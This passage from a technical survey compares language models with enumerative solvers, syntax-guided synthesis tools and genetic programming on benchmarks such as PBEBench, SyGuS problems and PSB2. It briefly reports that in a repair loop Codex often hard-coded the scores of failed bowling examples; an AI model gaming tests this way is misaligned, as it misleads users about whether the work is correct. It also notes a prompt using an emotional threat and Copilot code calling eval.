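A program generates each task. It draws random strings of two to six letters, then adds rewrites one at a time, each replacing text that occurs in the strings at that point. Running the whole chain gives the outputs. The easier set, PBEBench-Lite, has 1,008 tasks, each with five examples and a chain of two to five rewrites. The hard set has 1,216 tasks, each with 50 examples and a chain of up to 20 rewrites.

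Versions of the paper from after May 2025 give GPT-5 a single-attempt score of 72.4% on the easier set, compared with 62.5% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Open models that do not reason before answering scored below 5%. When GPT-5 received the correct rewrites in the wrong order, it restored a working order 99.7% of the time, so its main difficulty was finding the rewrites. Performance fell steadily as chains grew longer, and solve rates were below 5% on hard tasks with long chains. More examples helped FlashFill, but here they slightly lowered scores, perhaps because each one adds an output that the chain has to reproduce.

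The hard set is difficult for both traditions because it allows so many possible programs. Its 52 letters form 143,364 strings of one to three letters, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ possible rewrites and about 10²⁰⁶ possible chains of 20 rewrites. Many of these chains would leave the given strings unchanged, but the number of useful ones still grows exponentially with the length of the chain. FlashFill avoids this kind of growth by working backwards from the output and solving the pieces separately, but that fails here because each rewrite changes the text that the next one operates on.

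### ReaComp: turning reasoning into a synthesizer

In ReaComp, the work from May 2026 in which coding agents wrote synthesizers from another model's attempts, Naik and colleagues returned to these tasks. The attempts included failures and the reasoning behind them, but the agents never saw the original chains. They could run their synthesizers against the scoring program and correct them. Comparing one of these synthesizers with the language model alone gives the following:

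| System | Easier set | Cost | Hard set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, up to 32 attempts per task | 93.8% | $12.20 | 68.4% | $57.83 |
| Qwen coding agent working on each task separately | 87.2% | $85.38 | 24.9% | about $224 |
| One synthesizer written by the Qwen agent | 65.7% | $0.85 | 74.7% | $0.85 |
| That synthesizer, then gpt-oss-120b on the rest | 93.8% | $9.97 | 80.7% | $21.26 |
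| Seven synthesizers, then gpt-oss-120b on the rest | 93.9% | $14.94 | 85.8% | $19.89 |

The last row has the best results on both sets as of May 2026. On the easier set, the synthesizers hardly changed accuracy, and building all seven cost more than using them saved. On the hard set, the combination solved more tasks for about a third of the cost. The synthesizers finished a whole set in under five minutes, while the language model took about two days. The same Qwen agent did far better when it wrote one general search program than when it worked on the tasks one by one.

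The agents learned from the reasoning as well as the answers. When Naik and colleagues left the reasoning out, the resulting synthesizer's score on the hard set fell from 74.7% to 24.8%. Chance also played a large part, as three agents working from identical material produced synthesizers that scored between 51.8% and 74.7%. The method also raised accuracy on the hardest tier of logic-rule tasks from 34.4% to 58.0%.

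These scores measure something narrower than CodeARC's, because a PBEBench task counts as solved when the chain reproduces all the given outputs, with no test on new inputs. On the hard set, the synthesizers' correct chains were on average about five to eight letters longer than the original ones. In a test on 3,077 pairs of real ancestral and descendant languages, the synthesizers reached about 70% accuracy without any changes, and 80.1% when combined. When Naik and colleagues required compact sets of rules, accuracy fell to about 30%. Many of the solutions had patched individual words instead of finding general sound changes.

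### Contamination

Public example tasks can leak into training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists copies of a benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems, fine-tuning sets with similar questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise scores. Paraphrases count as leaks too. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the training data of language models. On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark's contents had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. A particular benchmark can still have a high rate.

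Without a description, a model has less to recognise, but the solution may still be in its training data. Li and Ellis solved every list-to-list problem in a well-known set from the synthesizer λ², but they note that many of those problems were plausibly in their model's training data. They included the drawing tasks partly because such programs are rarer on the web.

CodeARC's functions come from HumanEval, MBPP and the competition-style problems in APPS, all public since 2021. Wei and colleagues removed the descriptions and, in one version, the names. Removing the names lowered o3-mini's score by 6.8 points and the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, from 11.0% to 4.8%. A name such as `is_palindrome` describes the function but may also prompt the model to recall a solution it has seen, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. Even without names, a model could recognise a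 familiar function from its outputs.

PBEBench's random generator avoids the problem more thoroughly, because anyone can produce new tasks of the same difficulty. But people have little reason to write random chains of rewrites, so knowing which programs people usually write doesn't help solve these tasks. That knowledge is the main thing a language model adds to programming by example, and it lets a model recognize [2, 3, 5] as prime factors. Testing on random tasks therefore understates the value of a learned prior, though testing on familiar functions may overstate it. ReaComp has a smaller leak, because the roughly 100 tasks its agents studied were part of the benchmark.

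Contamination is less of a problem for comparisons that use the same model on both sides. If Olmo3-7B had seen some of CodeARC's functions in training, this would have helped it whether it chose its own queries or Chan and Cotterell's algorithm chose them. Contamination could therefore explain part of either score more easily than it could explain the 22-point difference between them.

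## Syntax-guided synthesis: cvc5 and GPT-5 on the same problems

A program that reproduces every example can still be wrong on other inputs. Syntax-guided synthesis avoids this by replacing the examples with a logical formula that the program must satisfy for all inputs. Researchers in the search tradition have written solvers for such problems since 2013, and in March 2026 Egolf and colleagues reported how GPT-5 performed on the same formulas.

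### A formula and a grammar

Rajeev Alur and nine colleagues set out the problem in 2013. As Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024), in *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, define it, a problem consists of four things:

- a background theory, such as arithmetic on whole numbers, which fixes the meaning of symbols like + and ≥;
- a name for the unknown function, here f;
- a formula that mentions f;
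- a grammar.

A solution is a function that the grammar can generate and that makes the formula true for every input. A proof that no such function exists also counts.

For the larger of two whole numbers, the formula has three conditions: f(x, y) ≥ x, f(x, y) ≥ y, and f(x, y) equals x or y. Without the last condition, any large enough number would do. A small grammar for this problem is:

```
Number    → x | y | 0 | 1 | Number + Number
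            | if Condition then Number else Number
Condition → Number ≥ Number
```

The grammar has no built-in maximum operation, since that would make the problem trivial. SyGuS-Comp (2019), the field's competition, gives two reasons for using a grammar: it shrinks the program space, and it can lead to better-optimised programs. For instance, if the grammar leaves out multiplication, the solver must find a program that uses only operations that need less computation.

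Examples fit the same format, because "f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9" is also a formula. Programming by example is therefore a special case in which the formula covers only a few inputs.

### Enumeration and the counterexample loop

Many solvers search from the bottom up, as CrossBeam does, but without a neural network to choose which programs to combine. They list the smallest programs first, store them, and use the grammar's rules to combine them into larger ones. Even the small grammar above gives 148 number-valued programs of up to five symbols, and the correct program, "if x ≥ y then x else y", has six.

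The search saves work by running each program on the example inputs and discarding any that gives the same outputs as a stored one. On the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), the 148 programs produce only 20 different lists of outputs. For example, x + y, y + x and x + y + 0 all give the same results. For every program the search would have built from a discarded one, it builds another with the same outputs from the stored one.

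This requires example inputs, and a formula supplies none. The solver gets them from a checker, a program such as Z3 that looks for an input on which a candidate violates the formula. If one exists, it becomes a new example. If the checker proves that none exists, the candidate is correct for all inputs. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and it goes back to work that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues published in 2006. For the maximum, with x listed before y, 0 and 1, it can run like this:

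| Round | Outputs needed so far | First program that fits | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | x | (0, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | y | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2 | x + y | (1, 1) |
| 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | if x ≥ y then x else y | None exists |

Four examples were enough to find a program that is correct for infinitely many inputs. The examples only guide the search, and the checker's proof establishes that the program is correct.

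The discarding is safe only for the current examples. The conditions x ≥ y and x ≥ 1 have the same truth values on the four inputs in the last round, so the search keeps whichever it lists first. Had it kept x ≥ 1, it would have proposed "if x ≥ 1 then x else y", which wrongly gives 1 for (1, 2). The checker would have found an input like this, and the new example would have separated the two conditions. This is why the simple form of the search starts again after every counterexample.

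CodeARC's checker cannot produce such a proof because it compares Python functions. Formulas about adding and comparing whole numbers are simple enough for a solver to decide.

For some problems, a solver can find a program without listing candidate programs. *CVC4SY for SyGuS-COMP 2019* (Reynolds, 2019) describes how CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, extracts a program from a proof. The solver assumes that for some x and y no output satisfies the formula, and looks for a contradiction. For the maximum of x and y, it only needs to consider the outputs x and y. The output x fails only if x < y, and y fails only if y < x, which cannot both be true. The program extracted from this proof returns x if x ≥ y and y otherwise.

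### The competition

From 2014 to 2019 the organisers ran an annual contest with a shared input format, so that any solver could attempt any problem. The first contest had a single track, which an enumerative solver won with 126 of 241 problems, according to *SyGuS-Comp 2016* (2016). Later contests added tracks for integer arithmetic, programming by example and loop invariants. Verification tools need loop invariants to prove programs correct. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when a loop starts, stays true after each pass, and implies the wanted result when the loop ends. For example, if a loop starts at n = 0 and adds 1 while n < 10, the invariant n ≤ 10 proves that n ends at 10.

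In the 2019 contest a solver earned five points for each problem solved, three for being among the fastest and one for being among the shortest. CVC4 won four of the five tracks. The results slides by Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2019), in *The 6th Competition on Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give these figures:

| Track | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, text | 210 | 204 |
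| Examples, strings of bits | 753 | 751 |
| Integer arithmetic | 88 | 87 |
| Loop invariants | 829 | 592 |
| General | 886 | 670 |

In the general track, another version of CVC4 solved 696 problems but lost on speed and solution length. Entrants solved nearly all the problems in the two tracks with examples, but their solvers only had to reproduce the given examples and were not tested on held-out inputs. The invariant track still had room for improvement, since its seven entries together solved 650 problems, 58 more than the winner alone. The organisers were planning further tracks in 2019 but have not run the contest since.

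### cvc5 against GPT-5

Egolf and colleagues took 148 problems from the regression tests in cvc5's code repository, which its developers rerun to check that their changes haven't broken anything. They kept only problems that have a solution. cvc5 ran in its default setting on four processor cores, with ten minutes per problem.

GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, with medium reasoning and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. The third system was an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, run on a powerful graphics processor. It answered the same prompt repeatedly until an answer passed or ten minutes were up, with no feedback on why earlier answers had failed. One program checked each answer against the grammar, and Z3 checked it against the formula.

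| System | Solved, of 148 | Mean time when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 143 | 28.7 seconds |
| cvc5 | 137 | 1.8 seconds |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 96 | 27.8 seconds |

GPT-5 solved ten problems that cvc5 did not, and cvc5 solved four that GPT-5 did not. Together they solved all but one of the 148 problems. GPT-5's lead of six is weak evidence that it is the better solver. If each system were equally likely to be the one to solve each of those 14 problems, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time. GPT-5's attempts at all 148 problems cost $2.62.

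Qwen usually succeeded on its first attempt or not at all. On the problems it failed, it typically made more than 400 attempts. In the two other families for which Egolf and colleagues counted distinct answers, it gave the same wrong answers many times. An enumerator can easily avoid such repetition.

They made the same kind of comparison on three more families of problems, each against a specialised tool. In reactive synthesis, the specification describes how a system that runs forever must respond to its inputs. For example, it might require that every request is eventually granted and that two users never hold the same resource at once. The solution is a machine with a finite number of states. In protocol synthesis, the synthesiser fills gaps in a protocol that several computers use to coordinate. The third family consists of recursive functions on lists and trees.

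| Family | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| Protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

Reactive synthesis is the only clear win for either side. GPT-5 fell short partly because of the test's limits, since it ran out of tokens on 72 problems and the checker timed out on 41 of its answers. Even if all of these had counted as correct, GPT-5 would have reached 342. It solved far fewer problems, 150, when it had to write its machines in a low-level circuit format instead of a more readable language.

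The protocol problems show that the grammar affects the two kinds of system differently. When Egolf and colleagues removed the grammar from both the prompt and the correctness check, GPT-5's score rose from 136 to 149, and Qwen's rose from 102 to 133. A grammar narrows the space of programs an enumerator must search. A language model already has a prior over programs, so the grammar is an extra constraint that it can violate.

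### How far the comparison can be trusted

Some of the choices favoured cvc5. Its developers keep those 148 problems because they want it to solve them, and it would probably score lower on most other collections. GPT-5 had a single attempt and received no counterexamples, while cvc5 could test candidates for ten minutes.

Other choices favoured GPT-5. Its hardware, which OpenAI does not disclose, was certainly far more powerful than four processor cores. The test files are public, so GPT-5 may have been trained on them. Egolf and colleagues also left out problems without a solution, although the field defines proving that a problem has no solution as half of the task. A checker that tests one program at a time cannot confirm a language model's claim that no program exists.

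cvc5 returns only programs that it has proved correct. GPT-5 returned 146 answers, of which three were wrong, and nothing in the answers showed which three. GPT-5 answers that pass a check by Z3 are as reliable as cvc5's, but the difference remains where checking is too slow to finish. In reactive synthesis, the checker also ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's answers, though these could still count because ltlsynt's method guarantees its results.

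The newest model Egolf and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so its scores are best read as a lower limit on what language models can now do on these problems.

### A grammar weighted by a model's guesses

Two hybrids from 2024 use a language model to decide which programs the search should try first. The model's wrong answers are useful in both, because an incorrect program often contains parts of a correct one.

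In 2024, Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, in *HYSYNTH*, applied the idea to programming by example. Bottom-up search cannot simply ask a language model what to try next. The model predicts a piece of code from everything before it, whereas the search builds the parts of a program before it knows where they will go. HYSYNTH therefore reduces the model's advice to one number for each grammar rule:

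1. It gives GPT-4o the grammar and the examples and samples 100 programs.
2. It counts how often the programs use each rule, adds one to every count so that no rule has probability zero, and turns the counts into probabilities.
3. It sets the cost of a rule to the negative logarithm of its probability, rounded up.
4. It runs the bottom-up search in order of total cost instead of size.

Suppose four rules can fill the same place in a program, and GPT-4o's samples use them 60, 30, 6 and 0 times. Adding one to each count gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.31, 0.07 and 0.01. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, rounded to whole numbers, give the rules weights of 1, 2, 4 and 7. The search tries programs with the more common rules first, but it can still reach the rule that GPT-4o never used.

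Barke and colleagues tested HYSYNTH on 299 tasks that involved solving visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, editing text, or manipulating arrays of numbers with Google's TensorFlow library.

| System | Solved, of 299 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of 100 programs | 6% |
| Search without guidance | 40% |
| Search guided by GPT-4o's programs | 58% |

Removing either the language model or the search makes HYSYNTH's results much worse. The difference is most striking on the TensorFlow tasks, where GPT-4o solved none by itself but the search solved 96% with its guidance. An earlier synthesizer for these tasks needed the user to supply any unusual constants, whereas HYSYNTH took them from GPT-4o's programs.

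GPT-4o also had trouble following the grammar. Only 37.5% of its programs in the text-editing domain were valid, though HYSYNTH could still count the operations in the invalid ones. Removing every rule missing from the samples made HYSYNTH perform worse in all three domains, and worse than unguided search on the puzzles and TensorFlow tasks.

For text editing, HYSYNTH builds on Probe, the search program introduced in *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020). Probe starts with equal weights and adjusts them as it searches, without a language model. HYSYNTH replaces these adjustments with weights from GPT-4o and solves more tasks than Probe.

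### Asking the model during the search

Li, Parsert and Polgreen used 609 problems from the competition, all specified by logical formulas. They left out programming by example, partly because GPT-3.5, given only examples, tended to write one "if" branch for each example. They first had GPT-3.5 try each problem up to six times. They asked it for a program in Lisp, then used a later prompt to have it translate the program into the solver's language. The first prompt also warned that 100 grandmothers would die if the answer was wrong. In preliminary tests, such emotional appeals raised the success rate by 8%.

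They then combined GPT-3.5 with enumeration in two ways. One counts the grammar rules in the model's failed answers and weights the search accordingly, much as HYSYNTH does. The other prompts the model repeatedly during the search. They show it the formula and a half-finished program, described as a student's work, and ask for helper functions to complete it. The helpers become new grammar rules, and the rules they use gain weight. Later prompts also include the latest failed candidate and its counterexample. Z3 checks the candidates in both versions.

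| System | Bit manipulation (384) | Arithmetic (87) | Invariants (138) | All (609) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 137 | 54 | 112 | 303 |
| Search without guidance | 253 | 34 | 22 | 309 |
| Search weighted by GPT-3.5's failed answers | 262 | 35 | 25 | 322 |
| Search that consults GPT-3.5 as it runs | 272 | 68 | 67 | 408 |
| cvc5 | 292 | 43 | 80 | 415 |
| GPT-3.5 first, then weighted search | 305 | 65 | 118 | 488 |

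The method in the last row solved 73 more problems than cvc5, but little of that gain seems to come from the weights, which raised the search's own score only from 309 to 322. Most of it probably comes from combining the problems solved by GPT-3.5 with those solved by the search. GPT-3.5 is good at invariants and the search is good at manipulating bits, so each can solve problems the other misses. The published results do not include the control that would have settled this, GPT-3.5 followed by unguided search. The weights did help a simpler search that picks rules at random, raising its score from 189 to 245.

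The version that consults the model as it runs gives better evidence of a real combination. It solved 99 more problems than the same search without guidance, and it found programs with more than 20 operators, whereas the unguided search found none with more than two.

GPT-3.5 alone solved half of these problems, and cvc5 solved 68%. By 2026, about two years later, GPT-5 alone was level with cvc5, although on a different and probably easier set of problems.

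### Later versions

HYSYNTH's main weakness is that it gives a rule the same weight wherever the rule appears in a program. Narcissus addresses this by scoring each rule by its position in the model's programs. Hinnerichs and colleagues compared the two approaches on 70 text-editing tasks, reusing the GPT-4o programs that Barke and colleagues had published for them. With the same kind of bottom-up search, HYSYNTH-style weights solved 48 tasks and Narcissus solved 49, but Narcissus tried about a tenth as many programs to reach its solutions. With a genetic search, Narcissus solved an average of 51.4 tasks.

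DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote short programs that mostly shared a structure, so the position of a rule was the best guide. GPT-4o's programs were about three times as long and seldom shared a structure, and for those, repeated fragments helped most.

*Distance-Guided Search in Program Synthesis with Imperfect LLM Solutions* also starts from a model's faulty programs but doesn't count rules. It measures how structurally similar each candidate is to the model's program and tries the closest candidates first.

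In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), the language model takes over the enumerator's part of the counterexample loop. It writes functions that estimate how close a situation is to a goal, so that a planning program can choose its next step. To keep the planner from getting stuck, any situation it reaches by improving this estimate must offer a further step that improves it again. A checker stops at the first situation that breaks this rule and returns it to the model, which revises the function. This takes far fewer attempts than returning only a score for the function. However, the checker examines a set of training problems, so a function that passes could still fail on a new one, whereas Z3's proof of the maximum program covers every pair of integers.

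## Genetic programming: PushGP, Copilot and GPT-4o on the same problems

Genetic programming evolves candidate programs instead of listing them in a fixed order, as enumerative solvers do. Nichael Cramer published the first paper on the idea in 1985, and John Koza evolved Lisp code in his 1992 book on the subject. Since 2021, several groups have compared genetic programming with language models on two shared sets of tasks.

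### How programs evolve

A run of genetic programming goes through these steps:

1. The computer creates a population of random programs, often several hundred or a thousand.
2. It runs every program on the examples and records how far each output is from the right one. The result is the program's fitness.
3. It selects parents, favouring programs with small errors.
4. It makes children from the parents. Mutation changes part of one parent at random, and crossover replaces part of one parent with a part of another.
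5. The children become the new population, and the process repeats from step 2 until a program reproduces every example or time runs out.

Suppose the examples are 1 → 2, 2 → 5 and 3 → 10, and the population includes the first two programs below.

| Program | Outputs for 1, 2 and 3 | Errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x × x + 3 | 4, 7, 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| x + x + 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 3 | 4 |
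| x × x + 1 | 2, 5, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Crossover can produce the third program by replacing the 3 in the first with the 1 from the second. A lucky mutation could do the same. Most children are no better than their parents, so the method needs many attempts.

Random changes are a problem in ordinary programming languages, because deleting one bracket from a Python program usually stops it from running. Lee Spector and colleagues designed the language Push to avoid this. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, such as numbers and text, and another for the program's own instructions. A stack is a pile from which the computer takes the most recent item first. For example, this program returns the length of a word plus one:

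```
in1 string_length 1 integer_add
```

Given "cat", the first instruction puts the word on the text stack. The second removes it and puts its length, 3, on the number stack. The third puts a 1 on that stack, and the last, `integer_add`, replaces both numbers with their sum, 4. If PushGP, the genetic programming system that evolves Push programs, deletes the 1 in a mutation, `integer_add` has only one number and does nothing, so the program returns 3. The result is wrong, but the program still runs and gets a score.

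Few people write software in Push, however, so programmers can't easily use the results. Grammar-guided genetic programming instead evolves code in languages such as Python. Like syntax-guided synthesis, it uses a grammar, so crossover can replace a condition only with another condition and a number only with another number.

### Lexicase selection

Tournament selection, a common way to choose a parent, draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the best overall score. Lexicase selection instead shuffles the examples for each parent and keeps only the programs that do best on the first example. From those it keeps the best on the second, and so on, until one program is left or the examples run out. If several are left, it picks one at random.

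Take a simplified version of the Fizz Buzz exercise, in which a program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and the number itself otherwise. The population has three programs:

| Program | 7 → 7 | 8 → 8 | 9 → Fizz | Examples passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: return the number | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| B: return the last digit | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| C: return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, otherwise nothing | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |

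Keeping the two programs with the best average would keep A and B, which behave identically on these examples, and lose C, the only program that recognises multiples of 3. Under lexicase selection, a third of the random orders begin with 9, which leaves only C. The other orders eliminate C and leave A and B tied, so each program becomes a parent a third of the time. If crossover then puts A's "return the number" where C returns nothing, the child solves the task.

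Running every program on every example takes a lot of time. Down-sampled lexicase selection tests programs on a random subset of the examples in each generation and uses the saved time to run more generations.

### PSB1 and PSB2

*General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) introduced 29 tasks from introductory programming textbooks, such as finding the median of three numbers and scoring a word in Scrabble. The suite, now known as PSB1, has rules for choosing training and test examples that made results from different systems comparable. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) surveys 54 papers that used the suite. Together, the systems in those papers had solved all but three of the tasks.

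PSB2 followed in 2021 with 25 harder tasks from programming courses and websites such as Code Wars, Advent of Code and Project Euler. Each task has a short description, a few examples of unusual cases and a million random examples. A system usually trains on 200 examples, starting with the unusual cases, and must then give correct outputs for 2,000 others. PushGP solved 13 of the tasks with standard lexicase selection and 17 with down-sampling.

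This is programming by example, but with far more examples than in FlashFill, whose users type one or two rows. Writing 200 examples by hand would often take longer than writing the program, so the method makes more sense where the examples already exist, as with measurements from an experiment.

### Copilot against the published results

Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, gave GitHub Copilot the description of each task in the PSB1 and PSB2 benchmarks, along with the first line of a Python function. They counted a task as solved if any of up to ten suggestions was correct. For genetic programming, they ran no new experiments and counted a task as solved if any published paper reported at least one success. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 PSB1 tasks, and the best kinds of genetic programming solved 25. On PSB2, Copilot solved 15 and genetic programming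 solved 17.

Some of these tasks were probably in Copilot's training data. When Sobania and colleagues typed only "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed the description and wrote a function that used American coins. In other cases, Copilot needed a clearer description. The PSB2 task Solve Boolean asks for the value of a logical expression such as "t|f", and Copilot failed until the researchers explained each symbol. Genetic programming doesn't depend on the wording because it works from the examples.

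A longer study by Sobania, Petke and colleagues (2024), *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis*, counted how often each system succeeded. It compared 100 Copilot suggestions per task, collected in June 2023, with published results from 100 runs of each genetic programming system.

| Suite | Copilot | PushGP, down-sampled | Grammar-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
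| PSB1, 29 tasks | 26 | 25 | 17 |
| PSB2, 25 tasks | 20 | 17 | – |

These totals hide a large gap in success rates, because a task counts as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Averaged over the PSB2 tasks, 51% of Copilot's suggestions were correct, compared with 19% of PushGP's runs. Of the 54 tasks in the two suites, Copilot did significantly better on 28 and genetic programming on three. The three include a PSB1 task that involves rearranging text into lines of a given number of words, where PushGP succeeded 91 times and Copilot once.

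Sobania and colleagues also compared the code itself on eight tasks. The grammar-guided programs were longer, with a median of about 30 lines for Fizz Buzz against Copilot's nine. They were also more varied, with 96% having a unique structure, compared with 28% for Copilot. But much of the evolved code is padding. In the researchers' example for the Scrabble task, many of the nested calculations do nothing useful. Two programs that use the same method with different padding count as different, so the variety is doubtful evidence for the researchers' view that evolution finds new strategies.

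Evolved code does have one practical advantage, since a grammar can exclude unsafe functions such as Python's `eval`. Copilot's solution to Solve Boolean passed the input to `eval`, which runs any text it receives as code and so lets attackers run their own.

### Codex with a repair loop

Language models often write a program that is nearly right. Liventsev, Grishina and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models*, built a system called SEIDR to correct such programs. It works as follows:

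1. Codex writes several drafts from the description and some examples.
2. SEIDR runs each draft on 100 further examples and keeps the drafts with the best scores.
3. For each of these, it tells Codex about an example that failed, with an instruction such as "Make sure that" followed by the input and the right output.
4. Codex writes several revised versions, which form the next generation.

Liventsev and colleagues use evolution with a language model in place of random mutation. Their best setting kept ten programs per generation and solved 19 PSB2 tasks in Python and 17 in C++, compared with PushGP's 17. Repeatedly repairing a single program did worse, as did writing up to 1,000 independent drafts without repair. So repair and keeping several programs both seem to matter, although the researchers ran each setting only once.

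Later results weaken this evidence. Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment six times per setting with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and found no population size that was consistently best. Over all settings, GPT-3.5 solved 18 tasks in Python at least once and Llama 3 solved 10, while Codex had solved 20. Grishina and colleagues also tried choosing which programs to repair by lexicase selection, which they borrowed from genetic programming. They ran GPT-4o once, in July 2024, and dropped it because the run cost $315.

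The repair loop could also make the programs worse. On the bowling-scoring task, the instructions about failed examples often led Codex to write programs that hard-coded the scores of those games.

Liventsev and colleagues stress that SEIDR needs under 1,000 programs per task, whereas each of PushGP's 100 runs has a limit of 60 million programs. This probably overstates the contrast, because the 60 million is most likely a count of executions. A standard PushGP run evolves 1,000 programs for 1,200 generations and tests each on 50 examples, which makes 1.2 million programs and 60 million executions. SEIDR tests each of its programs on 100 examples, so it makes up to 100,000 executions. That is still 600 times fewer than a single PushGP run, not counting the computation used to train Codex.

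### GPT-4o with and without descriptions

In August 2025, Hernandez and colleagues measured separately what descriptions and examples contribute. They gave GPT-4o each PSB2 task with examples only, with the description only, and with both, while PushGP received only examples. Every system had 100 attempts per task, first with 200 examples and then with 50. An attempt succeeded if its program was right on all the training examples and all 2,000 test examples.

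| | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, 200 examples | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| Tasks solved, 50 examples | 14 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Average success rate, 200 examples | 18% | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Successes on Fuel Cost, of 100 | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Successes on Spin Words, of 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |

PushGP and GPT-4o together solved 23 of the 25 tasks. Including a description raised the average success rate over all 25 tasks. With examples only, GPT-4o solved fewer tasks than PushGP but had a slightly higher average success rate.

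Fuel Cost and Spin Words show that different tasks are difficult for PushGP and GPT-4o. In Fuel Cost, the program divides each number in a list by 3, rounds down, subtracts 2 and adds up the results, so [12, 14] gives 2 + 2 = 4. The examples show only the total, and GPT-4o rarely worked out the rule from them. PushGP can approach it gradually, because a program that gets closer to the right total receives a better score. Spin Words reverses every word of five or more letters. A language model can easily recognize "lufpleh" as "helpful" backwards. PushGP would have to split the text, measure each word, reverse some of them and join them up again, and it failed in all 100 runs. Given a description, GPT-4o solved both tasks every time.

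With fewer examples, PushGP solved three fewer tasks and GPT-4o one fewer. But when GPT-4o was prompted with examples alone, its average success rate was higher with fewer of them (26%, up from 23%), and its successes on Spin Words rose from 52 to 80. A long list of examples may make the pattern harder for a model to pick out. PushGP needs many examples because it uses them to evaluate every program it creates.

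Six of the 17 tasks PushGP solved had three or fewer successes in 100 runs. A task that PushGP solves in 1% of runs has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of being solved at least once in 100 runs, so repeating the experiment could easily produce a different list. PushGP also solved 17 tasks in the earlier results that Sobania and colleagues used, but those included Square Digits and not Cut Vector, while these include Cut Vector and not Square Digits.

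GPT-4o's scores of zero also call for caution. Given only a description, it never solved Twitter, which checks whether a message has an acceptable length, or Indices of Substring, which finds every place where one text occurs in another. Copilot, using an older model, had solved these 89 and 82 times out of 100. Copilot had also solved Leaders and Vector Distance, the two tasks that neither PushGP nor GPT-4o solved. The prompt or the way the researchers checked the answers probably contributed to GPT-4o's failures on these tasks.

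PushGP solved five tasks that none of the GPT-4o versions solved, but Copilot had solved three of them. PushGP solved the other two, Bouncing Balls and Dice Game, three times each, and none of Copilot, Codex, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o solved either in Python.

### Three conditions for a fair comparison

None of the four comparisons meets all three of the conditions that Hernandez and colleagues proposed, which head the columns below.

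| Comparison | Same information | Same number of attempts | Comparable computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2021 | No: description against examples | No: up to ten suggestions against any success in the literature | No |
| Codex with repair, 2023 | No: description and examples against examples | No: one search against 100 runs | No |
| Copilot, 2024 | No: description against examples | Yes: 100 each | No |
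| GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes, in the version with examples only | Yes: 100 each | No |

The second condition is less even than it looks, because PushGP creates up to 1.2 million programs per attempt and checks them against the examples before returning one, while GPT-4o writes a single program and never runs it. If GPT-4o could write 100 programs for Fuel Cost and return one that fits all 200 examples, its 2% success rate would give a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance that at least one is right, well above PushGP's 56%. For Spin Words, ten programs would make success nearly certain. This assumes that a program that fits the 200 examples is also right on the test examples, which is usually but not always true. Generating many programs and testing them was already standard practice with Codex and AlphaCode.

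The third condition would favour PushGP. Hernandez and colleagues want a genetic programming run to evaluate enough programs to match the computation used to train and run the language model. They cite an estimate of $4.3 million for training GPT-3, the model from which Codex descends. If PushGP solves a task in 1% of runs, a hundred times more computation, spent on independent runs, would probably raise its chance of solving that task to 63%, but it might do nothing for Spin Words. The condition is also hard to justify from a user's point of view, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over millions of tasks, whereas PushGP starts again from random programs every time. The proposal is more useful for comparing the two search methods than for deciding which one to use.

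Giving PushGP and GPT-4o the same information about a problem doesn't mean they have the same prior knowledge. As with CodeARC, contamination could have helped GPT-4o even without a description, and in an earlier experiment by the same group it did best on problems that are common online. PushGP has no such training data, although people chose its instructions with this type of task in mind.

### Results since GPT-4o

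This comparison is out of date, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and nobody appears to have published PSB2 results for the models of late 2025 or 2026. Those models write far longer programs than any in PSB2, and they would very probably solve nearly all of its tasks from a description. Dice Game, for example, asks only for the probability that one die rolls higher than another with a different number of sides. It is less certain how well the newer models would do from examples alone, since current models still often fail to recover complex hidden programs, but GPT-4o's score of 15 tasks is a poor guide.

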